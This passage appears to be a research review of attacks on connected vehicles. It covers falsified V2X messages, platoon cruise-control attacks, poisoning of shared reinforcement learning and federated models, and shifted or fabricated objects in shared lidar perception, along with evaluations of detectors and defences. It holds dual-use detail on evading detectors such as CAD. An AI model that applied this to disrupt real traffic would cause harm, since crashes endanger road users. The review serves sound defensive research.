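Here g is the gap to the car in front, g_safe is the minimum safe gap, v_front is the speed of the car in front and v is the car's own speed. The constants k_d and k_v determine how strongly the car responds to each difference. If a false message sets v_front to zero, the second term becomes strongly negative and the unit commands the following car to slow down. The unit then slows the cars behind that one in response to its real braking.

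The researchers tested two kinds of false trajectory. In one, a car appears to stop suddenly as it enters the area. In the other, it appears to slow down gradually, so its reported speed and position stay consistent with each other and would pass a simple plausibility check.

The worst result came in heavy traffic with every car connected. When the attacker falsified data from half of the cars, average speed fell by 55%, from 24.4 to 10.9 mph. This average understates the disruption because it leaves out new cars that could not enter the simulated road when the queue grew too long. The total distance driven fell by 73%.

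False data did more damage when traffic depended more on shared data. In light traffic, again with data from half of the connected cars falsified, average speed was 24.8 mph when 20% of cars were connected, 18.5 mph when 50% were and 14.2 mph when all were.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that compares each car's reported position with the strength of its radio signal. Signals weaken with distance, so a strong signal from a car that is supposedly far away is suspicious. The roadside unit calculates the average mismatch for a string of cars. If the mismatch is too large, the unit drops the car whose removal reduces it most, and repeats this until the mismatch is within the limit.

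In light traffic with half of the cars connected, this defence restored most of the lost speed:

| Situation | Average speed without defence | Average speed with defence |
|---|---|---|
| No connected cars | 23.7 mph | – |
| Half connected, no attack | 26.9 mph | – |
| Half connected, false sudden stops | 18.5 mph | 26.2 mph |
| Half connected, false gradual slowing | 17.9 mph | 25.0 mph |

Under attack, the system was slower than ordinary traffic without cooperation, but adding the defence preserved most of the system's benefit. The test favoured the defence, however, because the simulated radio channel had only a little background noise. Real signals reflect off lorries and barriers, which makes distance hard to judge from signal strength. The researchers give no false positive rate.

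The attacker simulated by Zhao and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with their assumption that digital signatures work. It intercepts other cars' messages from the roadside, alters them and sends them on. A working signature would expose the alteration. A hacked car that falsifies its own messages is more plausible, but its signal would come from its true position. The gap between that position and the claimed one would start small and grow only as the two moved apart, so the defence might react later than it did in the simulation.

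### Junctions and roundabouts without signals

In *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues also studied roundabouts and junctions without signals. In their system, each car calculates its own speed, but a roadside unit keeps a single queue for all the approaches and tells each car which others it must avoid. Cars cross in the order they arrived.

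The attacker adds one invented car, which moves very slowly but breaks no rule. Real cars that come after it in the queue have to wait for it, even if they are on a different road. After seven simulated minutes, traffic had built up on the other approaches too. The researchers attribute this to the queue's fixed order, which prevents the roadside unit from letting other cars go ahead.

False data also caused collisions. In the roundabout, the researchers added a constant error to the data that one car received about another, and the two collided where their paths met. At a merge, they invented a car that accelerated hard and passed through the real car ahead of it, which led two real cars to collide. In another merge test, the data was accurate but arrived three seconds late, and the receiving car and the cars behind it braked sharply.

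Each of these is a single demonstration, so Ahmad and colleagues show that such collisions can happen but not how often. The cars in their model, as described, have no separate emergency brake that relies on their own radar or cameras. Such a brake might have prevented some of the collisions. The researchers tested no defences.

In the master's thesis *The Impact of Cyberattacks on Safe and Efficient Operations*, McManus (2021) simulated an urban network in which cars reserve a time slot at each junction. The attacks dropped or delayed the reservation requests at 1, 6 or 12 roadside units, with a success rate of 25%, 50% or 75%.

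| Attack | Average time per vehicle | Increase | Average crashes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 325.9 s | – | 0 |
| Dropped requests, 1 unit, 75% success | 332.4 s | 2.0% | 2 |
| Dropped requests, 12 units, 75% success | 393.2 s | 20.7% | 21 |
| Delayed requests, 1 unit, 75% success | 332.2 s | 1.9% | 2 |
| Delayed requests, 12 units, 75% success | 395.8 s | 21.4% | 20 |

McManus describes the worst cases as increasing delay by over 20%, but the figures measure each vehicle's total time in the simulation. Delay excludes the time a trip would take on an empty road, so its percentage increase would be larger.

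The number of compromised units mattered more than the success rate. McManus concludes that the priority should be to stop an attack from spreading beyond the first unit, but did not simulate a way to do this.

The crashes depend heavily on how the simulated car responds to a lost request, which is to assume that the junction is clear and drive in at full speed. It still slows down for a car directly ahead, so most crashes are side-on collisions, which tend to be more serious than rear-end ones. If cars instead stopped when they had no confirmed reservation, they would presumably avoid many of these crashes without having to detect the attack, though queues would be longer.

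### How a false acceleration travels down a platoon

Adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, so it can respond only once the gap or the closing speed has changed. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds radio messages that report speed and acceleration, so a follower can respond almost as soon as the vehicle ahead does. This faster response allows a platoon to drive with short gaps.

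A platoon must also be string stable, which means that a small error in one gap must not grow as it passes down the line. The ratio of the size of the error at one vehicle to its size at the vehicle ahead must not exceed 1 for any frequency of disturbance. Radar alone cannot achieve this if the gap is a fixed number of metres, so the platoon depends on its messages for stability as well as efficiency.

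A false report of acceleration can be more dangerous than a false report of braking, because the follower speeds up to match a vehicle that is not accelerating, and the gap closes. The radar detects the closing gap, but if the controller adds the radar and radio inputs together, a large enough false value can outweigh the radar. The vehicles further back then have little room to respond to real changes in speed ahead of them.

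van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, compared three controllers in a simulated platoon of eight vehicles:

- The constant-spacing controller keeps a fixed gap, which the researchers set between 5 and 20 metres. It uses the reported speed and acceleration of the leader and of the vehicle ahead.
- The Ploeg controller, named after its lead designer, keeps a gap that grows with speed. If messages stop arriving, it estimates the acceleration of the vehicle ahead.
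- The consensus controller uses the reported position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle in the platoon, and keeps a larger gap.

The leader's speed rose and fell in a regular wave around an average of 50 to 150 km/h. In the jamming tests, all messages stopped at a chosen moment. In the other tests, one follower sent false values.

| Controller | Jamming | False position | False speed | False acceleration |
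|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spacing | Crashes | No crashes | Crashes | Crashes |
| Ploeg | Some crashes, mainly at high speed | No crashes | No crashes | Crashes |
| Consensus | Crashes only if jamming starts late in the leader's acceleration | Crashes | No crashes | No crashes |

At least two kinds of attack caused crashes with each of the three controllers. False positions affected only the consensus controller because the other two do not use reported positions directly. The consensus controller tolerated false speeds and accelerations, probably because it takes every vehicle into account, so one false value has less influence.

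The researchers measured the severity of each crash by the difference in speed between the two vehicles at impact, which is a good predictor of injury. In the crashes caused by false positions, this difference ranged from 2 to 9 metres per second, or about 7 to 32 km/h. It depended on the false value and hardly at all on the platoon's speed. Among the crashes caused by false speeds, the worst happened in slower platoons, when the attacker claimed to be accelerating.

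Jamming introduces no false data, but it leaves followers with old data. Vehicles using the constant-spacing controller crashed whenever jamming began within a window of at least two seconds while the leader was accelerating, so an attacker would not need precise timing.

Larger gaps usually made crashes less severe, but not always. In one case, shorter gaps led to a crash between the attacker and the vehicle directly behind it. With 20-metre gaps, that vehicle stopped in time, but the next one ran into it. A test that covered only the attacker and the vehicle directly behind it would have counted the larger gap as a success.

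### Falling back to radar

Van der Heijden and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence in which the platoon stops using the radio when its data is missing or contradictory. The platoon would first estimate the missing values, as the Ploeg controller does, and then switch to ordinary adaptive cruise control before the estimates became too inaccurate. All the vehicles would have to switch together, since a mixture of controllers could be unstable.

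Falling back to radar is difficult because radar needs much longer gaps. In an earlier study that they cite, adaptive cruise control was string stable at a gap of 2.2 seconds. At 100 km/h that is 61 metres, while the vehicles in the constant-spacing platoon drive 5 to 20 metres apart. They would have to open up the gaps during the attack, and a sudden stop before they had done so could still cause a crash. A platoon that might have to fall back to radar would be safest with longer gaps from the start, but that would lose part of the benefit of cooperation.

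The crudest of these attacks should be easy to detect. The false accelerations went as high as 30 metres per second squared, and no ordinary car can accelerate or brake that hard. Van der Heijden and colleagues chose extreme values to find the greatest possible harm, and they expect plausibility checks to catch most of them. An attacker who falsified position, speed and acceleration so that they agreed with one another would be harder to detect.

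Cameras can provide an independent check on messages between vehicles. In the doctoral thesis *Secure Automated and Autonomous Systems*, Abdo (2022) simulated attacks on the messages that vehicles use to form and manage a platoon, including false reports of an obstacle. Some attacks caused crashes, and others delayed an emergency vehicle. Comparing the messages with camera data reduced the harm without much loss of performance. This check works only for claims that a camera can confirm, such as whether an obstacle is there. It is less useful for a vehicle's intended acceleration, which cannot be seen in advance.

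### What the simulations leave out

None of these simulations includes an operator who notices the problem. Chen and colleagues' attacker disrupts the same junction for an hour, and nobody switches the signals to a fixed timetable or sends a technician. Drivers do not reroute around the queue either, although this could relieve the junction or move the jam elsewhere. The long jams are therefore estimates of what happens if neither operators nor drivers respond.

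The automated cars in these simulations follow instructions unusually closely. In the merging study, they drive at exactly the recommended speed, apart from a limit that stops them from hitting the car ahead. In real traffic, a passenger who saw an empty road might override a car that had stopped unnecessarily, and a driver in a platoon might brake earlier or later than the controller would.

The simulations simplify radio conditions, which can make them better or worse than in practice. Ahmad and colleagues assume that without an attack every message arrives immediately, so their simulations leave out the ordinary losses that a real system has to tolerate. Van der Heijden and colleagues treat jamming as a complete loss of messages, which they acknowledge may exaggerate its effect.

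Crash results are the least complete. The platoon software could not simulate chain collisions reliably, so van der Heijden and colleagues recorded only the first crash in each run. A crash at 5 metres per second between two vehicles may be minor, but six more vehicles could be close behind or around them. The merging study does not count crashes and measures safety by variation in speed. Neither study can therefore show how many people an attack would injure.

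## Experiments on agents that learn from one another

The vehicles in the traffic simulations follow fixed rules. False data disrupts them, but traffic can recover once the false data stops. An agent that learns from a false message can keep making the same bad choice after the attacker has gone and pass the error on to other agents.

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes training-time attacks from test-time attacks. A training-time attack interferes with learning, so that the agent ends up with a poor policy (its learned rule for choosing actions) or one with a hidden harmful response to some trigger. A test-time attack misleads an agent after training. Li and colleagues assume that policies stay fixed once deployed. If that holds for a vehicle, false data on the road can make it act wrongly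 but can't change its policy.

### How a false value leads to the wrong road

Many programs that learn by trial and error use action values, or Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes a certain action now and chooses well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes tries another at random. After each action it corrects the estimate:

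new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent learning alone has to try every action many times. With experience sharing, it requests Q-values from its neighbours and merges them with its own, which can save many trials.

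Suppose a car chooses between a good road worth 8 and a bad road worth 5, and the trip ends after either one. The car's Q-values are correct, but a compromised neighbour reports 12 for the bad road and the true value for the good one. If the car averages the neighbour's values with its own, its value for the bad road rises to 8.5 and it takes that road. The reward is only 5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the value falls to 8.15. This is still above 8, so the car takes the bad road again. The value then falls to 7.84, and the car returns to the good road on its third trip.

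If the neighbour repeats the report before every trip, the car never recovers and takes the bad road every day. Each report moves the value halfway towards 12, while each trip moves it only a tenth of the way towards 5. The value settles near 11.4 when the car chooses a road, drops to 10.7 after the trip and rises again with the next report.

A single false low value can do more damage. If the neighbour reports 0 for the good road, the average is 4, and the car switches to the bad road. It then stops collecting the good road's rewards, which would correct the error. If it picks a road at random on 8% of its trips, the rate in the robot experiments described next, it will try the good road about once in 25 trips. It needs three tries to raise the value above 5, so the error lasts about 75 trips.

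### A defence for robots that share experience

In *BRNES*, Hossain, La and colleagues tested a defence against false advice in a simulated grid, where robots learn to reach a goal while obstacles move at random. Some of the robots are Byzantine agents. When another robot asks for advice, they shuffle their Q-values among the possible actions and add false values about as large as the highest reward.

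A robot using BRNES asks for advice only from robots in a zone around it. All robots start each episode (one attempt at the task) in random places, so the same attacker rarely advises the same robot for long. The robot averages its neighbours' values, then gives that average a weight of 15% and its own value a weight of 85%. In the road example, a report of 12 would raise the car's value for the bad road from 5 to only 6.05, so the car would stay on the good road.

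The researchers compared BRNES with two earlier methods. AdhocTD shares values without protection. DA-RL adds random noise to advice but has neither the zone nor the weighting. The table gives the average computing time the robots spent learning before they reached the goal.

| Grid | Attackers | AdhocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 5 robots | 0% | 91 s | 700 s | 552 s |
| 5 × 5, 5 robots | 40% | 4,170 s | 970 s | 754 s |
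| 10 × 10, 10 robots | 0% | 750 s | 1,033 s | 1,189 s |
| 10 × 10, 10 robots | 40% | 15,640 s | 2,660 s | 1,878 s |
| 30 × 30, 20 robots | 0% | 45,488 s | 71,479 s | 61,694 s |
| 30 × 30, 20 robots | 40% | 245,426 s | 146,296 s | 103,787 s |

On the middle grid, the attack made unprotected learning 21 times slower, while BRNES took 58% longer than it did without attackers. With 30% attackers, BRNES's Q-values settled in under 200 episodes, compared with about 400 for DA-RL and 900 for AdhocTD. AdhocTD took the fewest steps to the goal when there were no attackers, but BRNES took the fewest when there were some.

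When there were no attackers, BRNES took 58% longer than AdhocTD on the middle grid and six times as long on the smallest. The published times don't include any share of attackers between 0 and 20%, so they don't show how common attackers must be before the defence is worth the extra time.

Weighting alone also only delays a persistent attacker. In the road example, if the same neighbour keeps reporting 12 and nobody else gives advice, the fourth report raises the bad road's value to 8.35 and the car takes it. Honest neighbours offer better protection. If three report 5 and the attacker reports 12, the average advice is 6.75, and the bad road's value cannot rise above that. With these numbers, the attack succeeds only if more than three-sevenths of the advice is false, although a more extreme false value would lower this threshold.

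It is less clear how much the honest advice helps. To protect privacy, BRNES makes each advisor scramble its own values. With four actions and the privacy setting used in the main experiments, the paper's formula implies that an honest advisor gives the right value for an action 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among its four values. Hossain and colleagues did not test robots that learn alone. Much of BRNES's resilience may therefore come from ignoring most advice, honest or not.

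### False values hidden in privacy noise

Differential privacy adds random noise to shared data so that nobody can work out the sender's private information, but this noise can also help an attacker. A receiver might check advice by rejecting any value that differs from a typical past value by more than a set threshold. Once honest senders add noise, many of their values fail this check, and the operator has to raise the threshold. An attacker can then send values that are further from the truth. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which lets the attacker send values even further from the truth.

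In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hossain and La (2023) built an attack based on this principle. The attacker's noise resembles the noise from honest robots but is not centred on zero, so it pushes the learner in a direction the attacker chooses. They tested the attack on a system much like BRNES, in which robots gave their own values a weight of 90%. The results below are for ten robots on a 10 × 10 grid, averaged over ten runs.

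| Attackers | Steps to goal after 5,000 episodes | Episodes to reach the best reward | Episodes until Q-values converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.4 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

With two attackers among the ten robots, the trip to the goal took 51% more steps, and with four it took 64% more, so the first two attackers caused most of the increase. With 20% attackers, the Q-values took 2,800 episodes to meet the study's test of convergence, and the robots were still taking longer trips at episode 5,000. This suggests they had settled on worse choices, like the car whose value for the bad road stays near 11.4.

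The evidence that the attack escapes detection is weaker. It comes from a separate test on 100 random numbers, in which the attack increased the average error without increasing the number of values flagged. For the learning experiments, the paper lists thresholds of 100 and 100,000, while the largest reward is 10. If the detector used these thresholds, it could never have flagged a believable value. But they may be visit counts carried over from BRNES, which uses the same symbols and numbers to determine when a robot may ask for advice. Hossain and La did not test a defence designed for this attack.

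Later work found the same weakness in federated learning, where vehicles share changes to a model instead of Q-values. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, identify privacy noise as a new way to poison a model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, challenge earlier research suggesting that such noise protects against hidden triggers. They found that leading defences could filter out attackers who skipped the required noise, but adding the noise concealed the signs of an attack. Detector tests should therefore include the privacy noise the real system will use.

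### One model trained by many vehicles

An early experiment showed that a small amount of interference can make shared training fail. In *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge*, Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020) had 16 agents train one policy for the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Faulty agents sometimes did the opposite of what the policy had chosen, without registering the error. Pong training worked with 10% wrong actions but failed with 20%. Breakout training failed with 10% and was acceptable with 2.5%.

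These percentages are shares of one agent's actions. Measured against all 16 agents' actions, training failed when errors reached about 1.3% in Pong and about 0.6% in Breakout. It made little difference whether one agent made all the errors or several agents shared them. The system had no defence against the errors. Tolerance differed even between these two simple games, so a figure measured on one task may not hold for another.

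Researchers have developed many rules for discarding suspicious contributions. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them in a simulator based on drone recordings of a motorway in Baltimore. Automated cars had to avoid a collision when the vehicle in front braked to a stop. Ten agents trained the shared model, and two of them sent changes designed to damage it.

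Without an attack, the shared model avoided a collision in every test, while an agent that trained alone did so in 89%. When the server simply averaged the changes, the attacks cut the shared model's rate to between 8% and 15%, far below that of the agent that trained alone. Each of the ten rules, including trimmed averaging, stopped some attacks completely, but each also failed against at least one of the eight main attacks, and the cars then avoided a collision less than 15% of the time.

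The researchers attribute such failures partly to the task. Most of the rules come from ordinary federated learning, where honest participants send fairly similar changes. Cars that learn by trial and error meet different situations, so their honest changes differ more, and an unusual change is weaker evidence of an attack.

Their own defence, SecApp, keeps a change only if it is close to more than half of all the changes received. It picks the most central of these and measures that change's distance from the previous round's result. It then averages all the changes whose distance from that result is at most λ times as large. With λ = 10, the cars avoided every collision under all eight attacks, and in further tests they did so with up to 40% malicious agents. SecApp wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 3.8% of honest agents, which matters little when the only consequence is that one car's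 contribution is left out.

The choice of λ is critical, however. Four of the eight attacks succeeded with λ = 1, and two succeeded with λ = 100. An operator would have to choose λ without knowing which attack to expect. SecApp also relies on most agents being honest, and a Sybil attacker could outnumber the honest agents with fake identities.

### A finished policy with false observations

The merging vehicles in the traffic simulations used a hand-designed controller. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studies four simulated vehicles that instead learned to merge. Each vehicle bases its decisions on its own position and speed and those of up to four neighbours.

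The researchers trained three versions of the policy with random errors in this data. They then held each version fixed and trained an attacker against it. The attacker controlled only the size and direction of the errors in position and speed, within a limit. It could not choose which vehicle received false data or which neighbour the data described.

| Policy | Collisions, random errors | Collisions, trained attacker | Time steps to merge, random errors | Time steps to merge, trained attacker |
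|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.2% | 18.4% | 17.39 | 18.45 |
| Improved training | 14.4% | 10.6% | 17.55 | 18.90 |
| Improved training and error detection | 12.9% | 13.3% | 17.54 | 18.86 |

For two of the three policies, the more skilful attack led to fewer collisions. The attacker had learned to reduce the vehicles' total reward, which falls when they collide but also when they are slow. In one example, the false data made vehicle 2 appear further back and slower than it was. Vehicle 4 braked to avoid it, and vehicles 1 and 3 braked as well. No vehicles collided, but the last one merged late. In another example, the false data made vehicle 2 appear further forward than it was. The gap wrongly appeared safe to vehicle 4, and the two vehicles collided.

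In a test that counted only collisions, the stronger attack would have appeared to improve safety. Shi and colleagues did not train an attacker solely to cause collisions, so false data may be able to cause more collisions than these figures show. They also deliberately made the task hard, which partly explains the high collision rates. Even with accurate data throughout, the standard policy had a collision in 11.3% of runs.

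The error detector compares each neighbour's reported movement with that neighbour's recent path. It estimates how likely the data is to be false and calculates a corrected position. In 1,000 runs it caught 95.8% of false observations and wrongly flagged 37 of 59,748 true ones, a false positive rate of 0.06%. It cut the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres. Gradual errors were harder to catch. When a false position drifted by one metre per time step, the detector identified it only once the error had reached four metres.

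Training the vehicles and the attacker together gave better results. Averaged over six training runs, the collision rate under attack was 12.5% with the full defence and 22.9% with the standard policy. The best defended policy had a collision rate of 2.4% when the data was accurate and 10.1% when it faced a new attacker trained against it, so false data still made collisions about four times as frequent.

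### An attacker who holds back

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, proved that an attack may leave no sign for a detector to find. In their model, a team agrees on a joint plan, and hidden Byzantine agents can replace their own part of it at the last moment. The other members observe the plan, the reward and the resulting situation, but not the substituted actions. Filtering messages does not help, because the harm comes from the compromised agents' actions.

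To illustrate the proof, suppose two plans work equally well as long as a compromised member behaves normally. In one possible world the member could ruin plan A, and in the other it could ruin plan B. If it has not yet ruined either plan, the team's records are identical in both worlds, so no learning method can identify the safe plan. In at least one of the worlds, the team will keep choosing the vulnerable plan at least half the time on average, however many episodes it observes.

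Sun and Wang also give a learning method for a team whose attacker always does its worst. Because the harm then appears in the rewards, the method's average shortfall from the best guaranteed result shrinks towards zero. This guarantee assumes that the team can solve a difficult planning problem at each step, and Sun and Wang give no efficient way to solve it. An attacker such as a captured drone might instead wait before doing harm, so a long record without trouble is not evidence of safety, and testers have to provoke the worst behaviour themselves.

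### Which fleets would be exposed

None of these experiments used a commercial fleet, and none of the studies identifies one whose vehicles learn from one another on the road. Zhang and colleagues name Google and Waymo as companies that use reinforcement learning in practice. Using reinforcement learning does not by itself expose a company to these attacks, because the company can train a policy in its own simulators without accepting Q-values or model changes from vehicles on the road.

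A vehicle's exposure depends on whether and how its policy is updated after it leaves the factory. Vehicles that exchanged Q-values while driving would be directly exposed to the attacks on BRNES, with little time to check the advice. A company that merged model changes from its customers' cars would face the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it could test each new version before installing it. If a company trains centrally on recordings from its fleet, an attacker would have to falsify enough of them to affect the model. If the policy never changes after delivery, an attacker can interfere with its training only through the developer, though false observations like those in the merging study can still mislead it on the road.

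## Recorded road data and driving simulators: false objects in shared perception

In the learning experiments, false data described vehicles that were known to exist. Collaborative perception gives an attacker more options because a car also acts on objects that only its neighbours have detected. False data can add, remove or move objects in the car's picture of the road. Researchers have tested all three on recorded road data and in driving simulators, mostly with lidar data.

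### What vehicles can share

A lidar scans its surroundings about ten times a second. Each scan, or frame, produces a cloud of points where the laser beams hit something. A neural network converts the points into a feature map, a grid of the area seen from above in which each cell holds numbers that the network has learned to compute. The network then uses this map to predict a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian. Vehicles can share the points, the feature maps or the boxes.

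In early fusion, vehicles share raw lidar points, which preserves the most detail but needs the most bandwidth. To add a car, an attacker has to send points that a real lidar could have recorded, with a plausible shadow behind the invented car. To remove a real car, the attacker surrounds it with false points in a shape that the network does not recognise as a vehicle. Leaving out the car's points is not enough, because other vehicles still send theirs.

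Most current research uses intermediate fusion, in which vehicles share feature maps to save bandwidth. The attacker's false data no longer has to be something a lidar could produce, but the attacker has to know how the receiving network will respond to altered feature maps. Attackers in these studies usually work this out using a copy of the network or a similar one.

In late fusion, vehicles share only the finished boxes. The V2X object list that Ansari and colleagues analysed is one such message. An attacker can add an object by adding a box to the list. Moving an object is also easy, because a car that receives two overlapping boxes keeps only one, which may be the false one. Removing an object is much harder, because leaving a box off one list does not delete it from the others.

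### Adding and removing objects

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested all three forms on OPV2V, a dataset recorded in the CARLA driving simulator. It used 300 scenarios for adding objects and 300 for removing them. In each scenario, three to five vehicles shared data, and one of them was the attacker. The false or hidden object was within 30 metres of the victim.

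| Shared data | Success in adding an object | Success in removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished boxes (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test of success was lenient. Adding an object counted as a success if any detected box touched the intended place, and removing one counted if no box did. Late fusion almost completely prevented removal, because an object stays in the combined results if even one honest vehicle reports it, but it gave no protection against added objects.

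The attacks also worked under poor radio conditions. When the researchers randomly dropped 10% of the messages, the success rate fell by 10% to 20% but stayed above 60%.

The researchers then recorded eight scenarios with three lidar-equipped Lincoln cars at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. They inserted false data into the recordings and examined how Baidu's Apollo driving software responded. In one scenario, a car was turning right when a false vehicle appeared to cross its path. It was present in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped for it.

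In another scenario, a car pulled out of a parking place while a vehicle approached from behind. The attack hid the approaching vehicle for 45 frames. The vehicle reappeared in the last five, too late for Apollo to react, and Apollo reported a collision. The sensor data and radio delays came from real cars, but the collision was simulated.

### Comparing maps of the road

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also built a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle uses its own lidar to divide the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas, and broadcasts the result as a map of about 10 kilobytes. A receiving car first compares the maps. If a spot is marked as free on one map and occupied on another, at least one map is wrong.

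The car then merges the maps, relying on its own when they conflict, and compares the result with the boxes drawn around detected objects. A box on free road suggests that an object was added, and an occupied area without a box suggests that one was removed.

The researchers report that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate below 3%. In the detailed results for early and intermediate fusion, CAD raised an alarm at the right spot in 81% to 84% of attack attempts. Some attempts failed and left nothing to detect. The 91.5% figure probably excludes them, since dividing the alarms by the number of successful attacks gives about that rate. The false positive rate was about 2% for three of the four attacks and 5.6% for removing objects under early fusion.

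CAD was less accurate for small objects, because ordinary map errors are large compared with a person or a bicycle. Its false positive rate rose to about 14% for pedestrians and 6% for cyclists.

On the Mcity recordings, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. It works only if an honest vehicle can see the area that the false data describes. In the simulated scenarios, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Coverage would be lower on today's roads, where few vehicles share perception data.

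### Why a half-metre shift escapes detection

CAD has to ignore small conflicts, because honest vehicles scan the road at slightly different moments and do not know their own positions exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, exploited this tolerance. Their attack, PosePert, keeps every object in the scene but moves one slightly.

If an attacker invents a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, its box covers 7.2 square metres of road that honest vehicles have marked as free. If the attacker instead moves a real car of the same size half a metre sideways, at most 2 square metres of its box lie on free road. In the researchers' example, CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres.

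Defences that compare boxes have the same weakness, because they treat two boxes as the same object if they overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For this car and its shifted copy, the overlap is 57%, so the two boxes still appear to match.

Defences that compare feature maps also miss the shift, because the false data changes only a small part of the map. LUCIA, for example, gives each vehicle a trust score based on how much its whole map differs from the others'. The false data alters only about 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 cells, so the attacker's trust score in the tests fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

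An earlier attack avoided detection by placing false objects where the victim could not see. In a typical example, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim, too far to affect its driving much. PosePert can change the apparent position of a car in the next lane, in full view of the victim's own sensors.

### How repeated shifts mislead a car

Driving software links the boxes from successive frames into a track, estimates the object's speed and direction, and predicts its path over the next few seconds. One slightly misplaced box would hardly affect a car's driving by itself, but a small error can grow at each of these steps.

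Suppose a car in the next lane appears to drift half a metre sideways over three frames, or 0.3 seconds, a speed of 1.7 metres per second. If the victim's software projects that speed over two seconds, it predicts that the car will move 3.3 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, and the victim brakes for a lane change that isn't happening.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao call this a move-in attack. A move-out attack shifts the perceived position of a real obstacle out of the victim's lane, so that the victim brakes late or not at all. In their tests, shifts of up to half a metre per frame produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, and the predicted path was typically 3 to 5 metres off.

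The error does not always grow. Some tracking software almost entirely smoothed out a very small shift. When the other car was crossing the victim's path at a right angle, a shift did little to bring its predicted path closer to the victim. On one curved road, the false path was 6.6 metres off but led away from the victim.

### Results on single frames

Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested whether an attacker could control where a detected box appears. They used 300 cases from OPV2V and 200 from V2X-Real, a real-world dataset recorded by two cars and two roadside units. In each case, the attacker tried to shift a car's box by 0.5 to 2 metres under intermediate fusion. A shift counted as successful if the detected box and the intended box overlapped by more than 50%.

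The attack succeeded in 75% to 94% of the OPV2V cases, depending on the perception model, and in 76% of the V2X-Real cases. With a required overlap of 70%, the success rate fell to between 34% and 57% on OPV2V and to 46% on V2X-Real.

### Results on recorded scenarios

The second set of tests used 102 sequences of frames from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real, all with another car already close to the victim. The attacker could shift that car's apparent position by at most half a metre in each frame. The researchers counted a scenario as dangerous if the other car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, a distance that would trigger emergency braking in common driving software.

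On OPV2V, between 19% and 50% of scenarios became dangerous, depending on the perception model and on which prediction software the attacker and victim used. The researchers' summary gives 25% to 50%, which leaves out some results for an attacker who could query the victim's prediction software but not inspect it.

On V2X-Real, only 7% to 11% of scenarios became dangerous, compared with 25% to 50% in OPV2V's simulated traffic. The attacker controlled single boxes about as well as on some OPV2V models, so the traffic itself may explain part of the difference. Without an attack, the average predicted distance between the cars was about 7 metres on V2X-Real and 4.6 metres on OPV2V. The higher range should therefore not be used as an estimate for real roads.

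### Results in closed-loop simulation

A car in recorded road data cannot brake in response to false data. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most V2X datasets have this limitation, and that tests on them miss the compounding effects of a vehicle's own decisions. A closed-loop simulation includes these effects, because the vehicle's reaction changes what happens next.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran 22 such simulations in CARLA. In the 12 move-in cases, the road ahead of the victim was clear, but a car in the next lane appeared to cut in. The victim braked unnecessarily in nine of these cases. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In the worst case it slowed from 22 to 6.5 km/h.

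In the ten move-out cases, a stopped car partly blocked the victim's lane. The attack delayed braking in four of them. The time left before a collision, at the current speed, fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Some of these runs ended in collisions, including two at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

With so few runs, the rates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 43% to 95% for unnecessary braking and 12% to 74% for delayed braking. The victim also did not always brake when the researchers repeated a move-in attack on a road where it was expected to work.

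In the simulations, only the victim and the attacker shared data, so no honest vehicle could provide data that contradicted the false position. In the single-frame tests, additional honest vehicles made the attack slightly less accurate but did not stop it. The reported speeds in the simulations were also low, around 22 km/h. The simulations therefore show that a small shift can make a car brake or crash, but give little idea of how severe the consequences would be on a fast road.

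### Checking one object at a time

The researchers set each defence to a false positive rate of 5%, so random guessing would catch 5% of attacks. In the recorded scenarios, CAD caught between 5% and 13%. LUCIA and MADE, another defence based on feature maps, caught between 4% and 9%.

CAD's weakness is specific to small shifts. It did better on the larger shifts in the single-frame tests, catching 47% to 73% of the full attacks on OPV2V.

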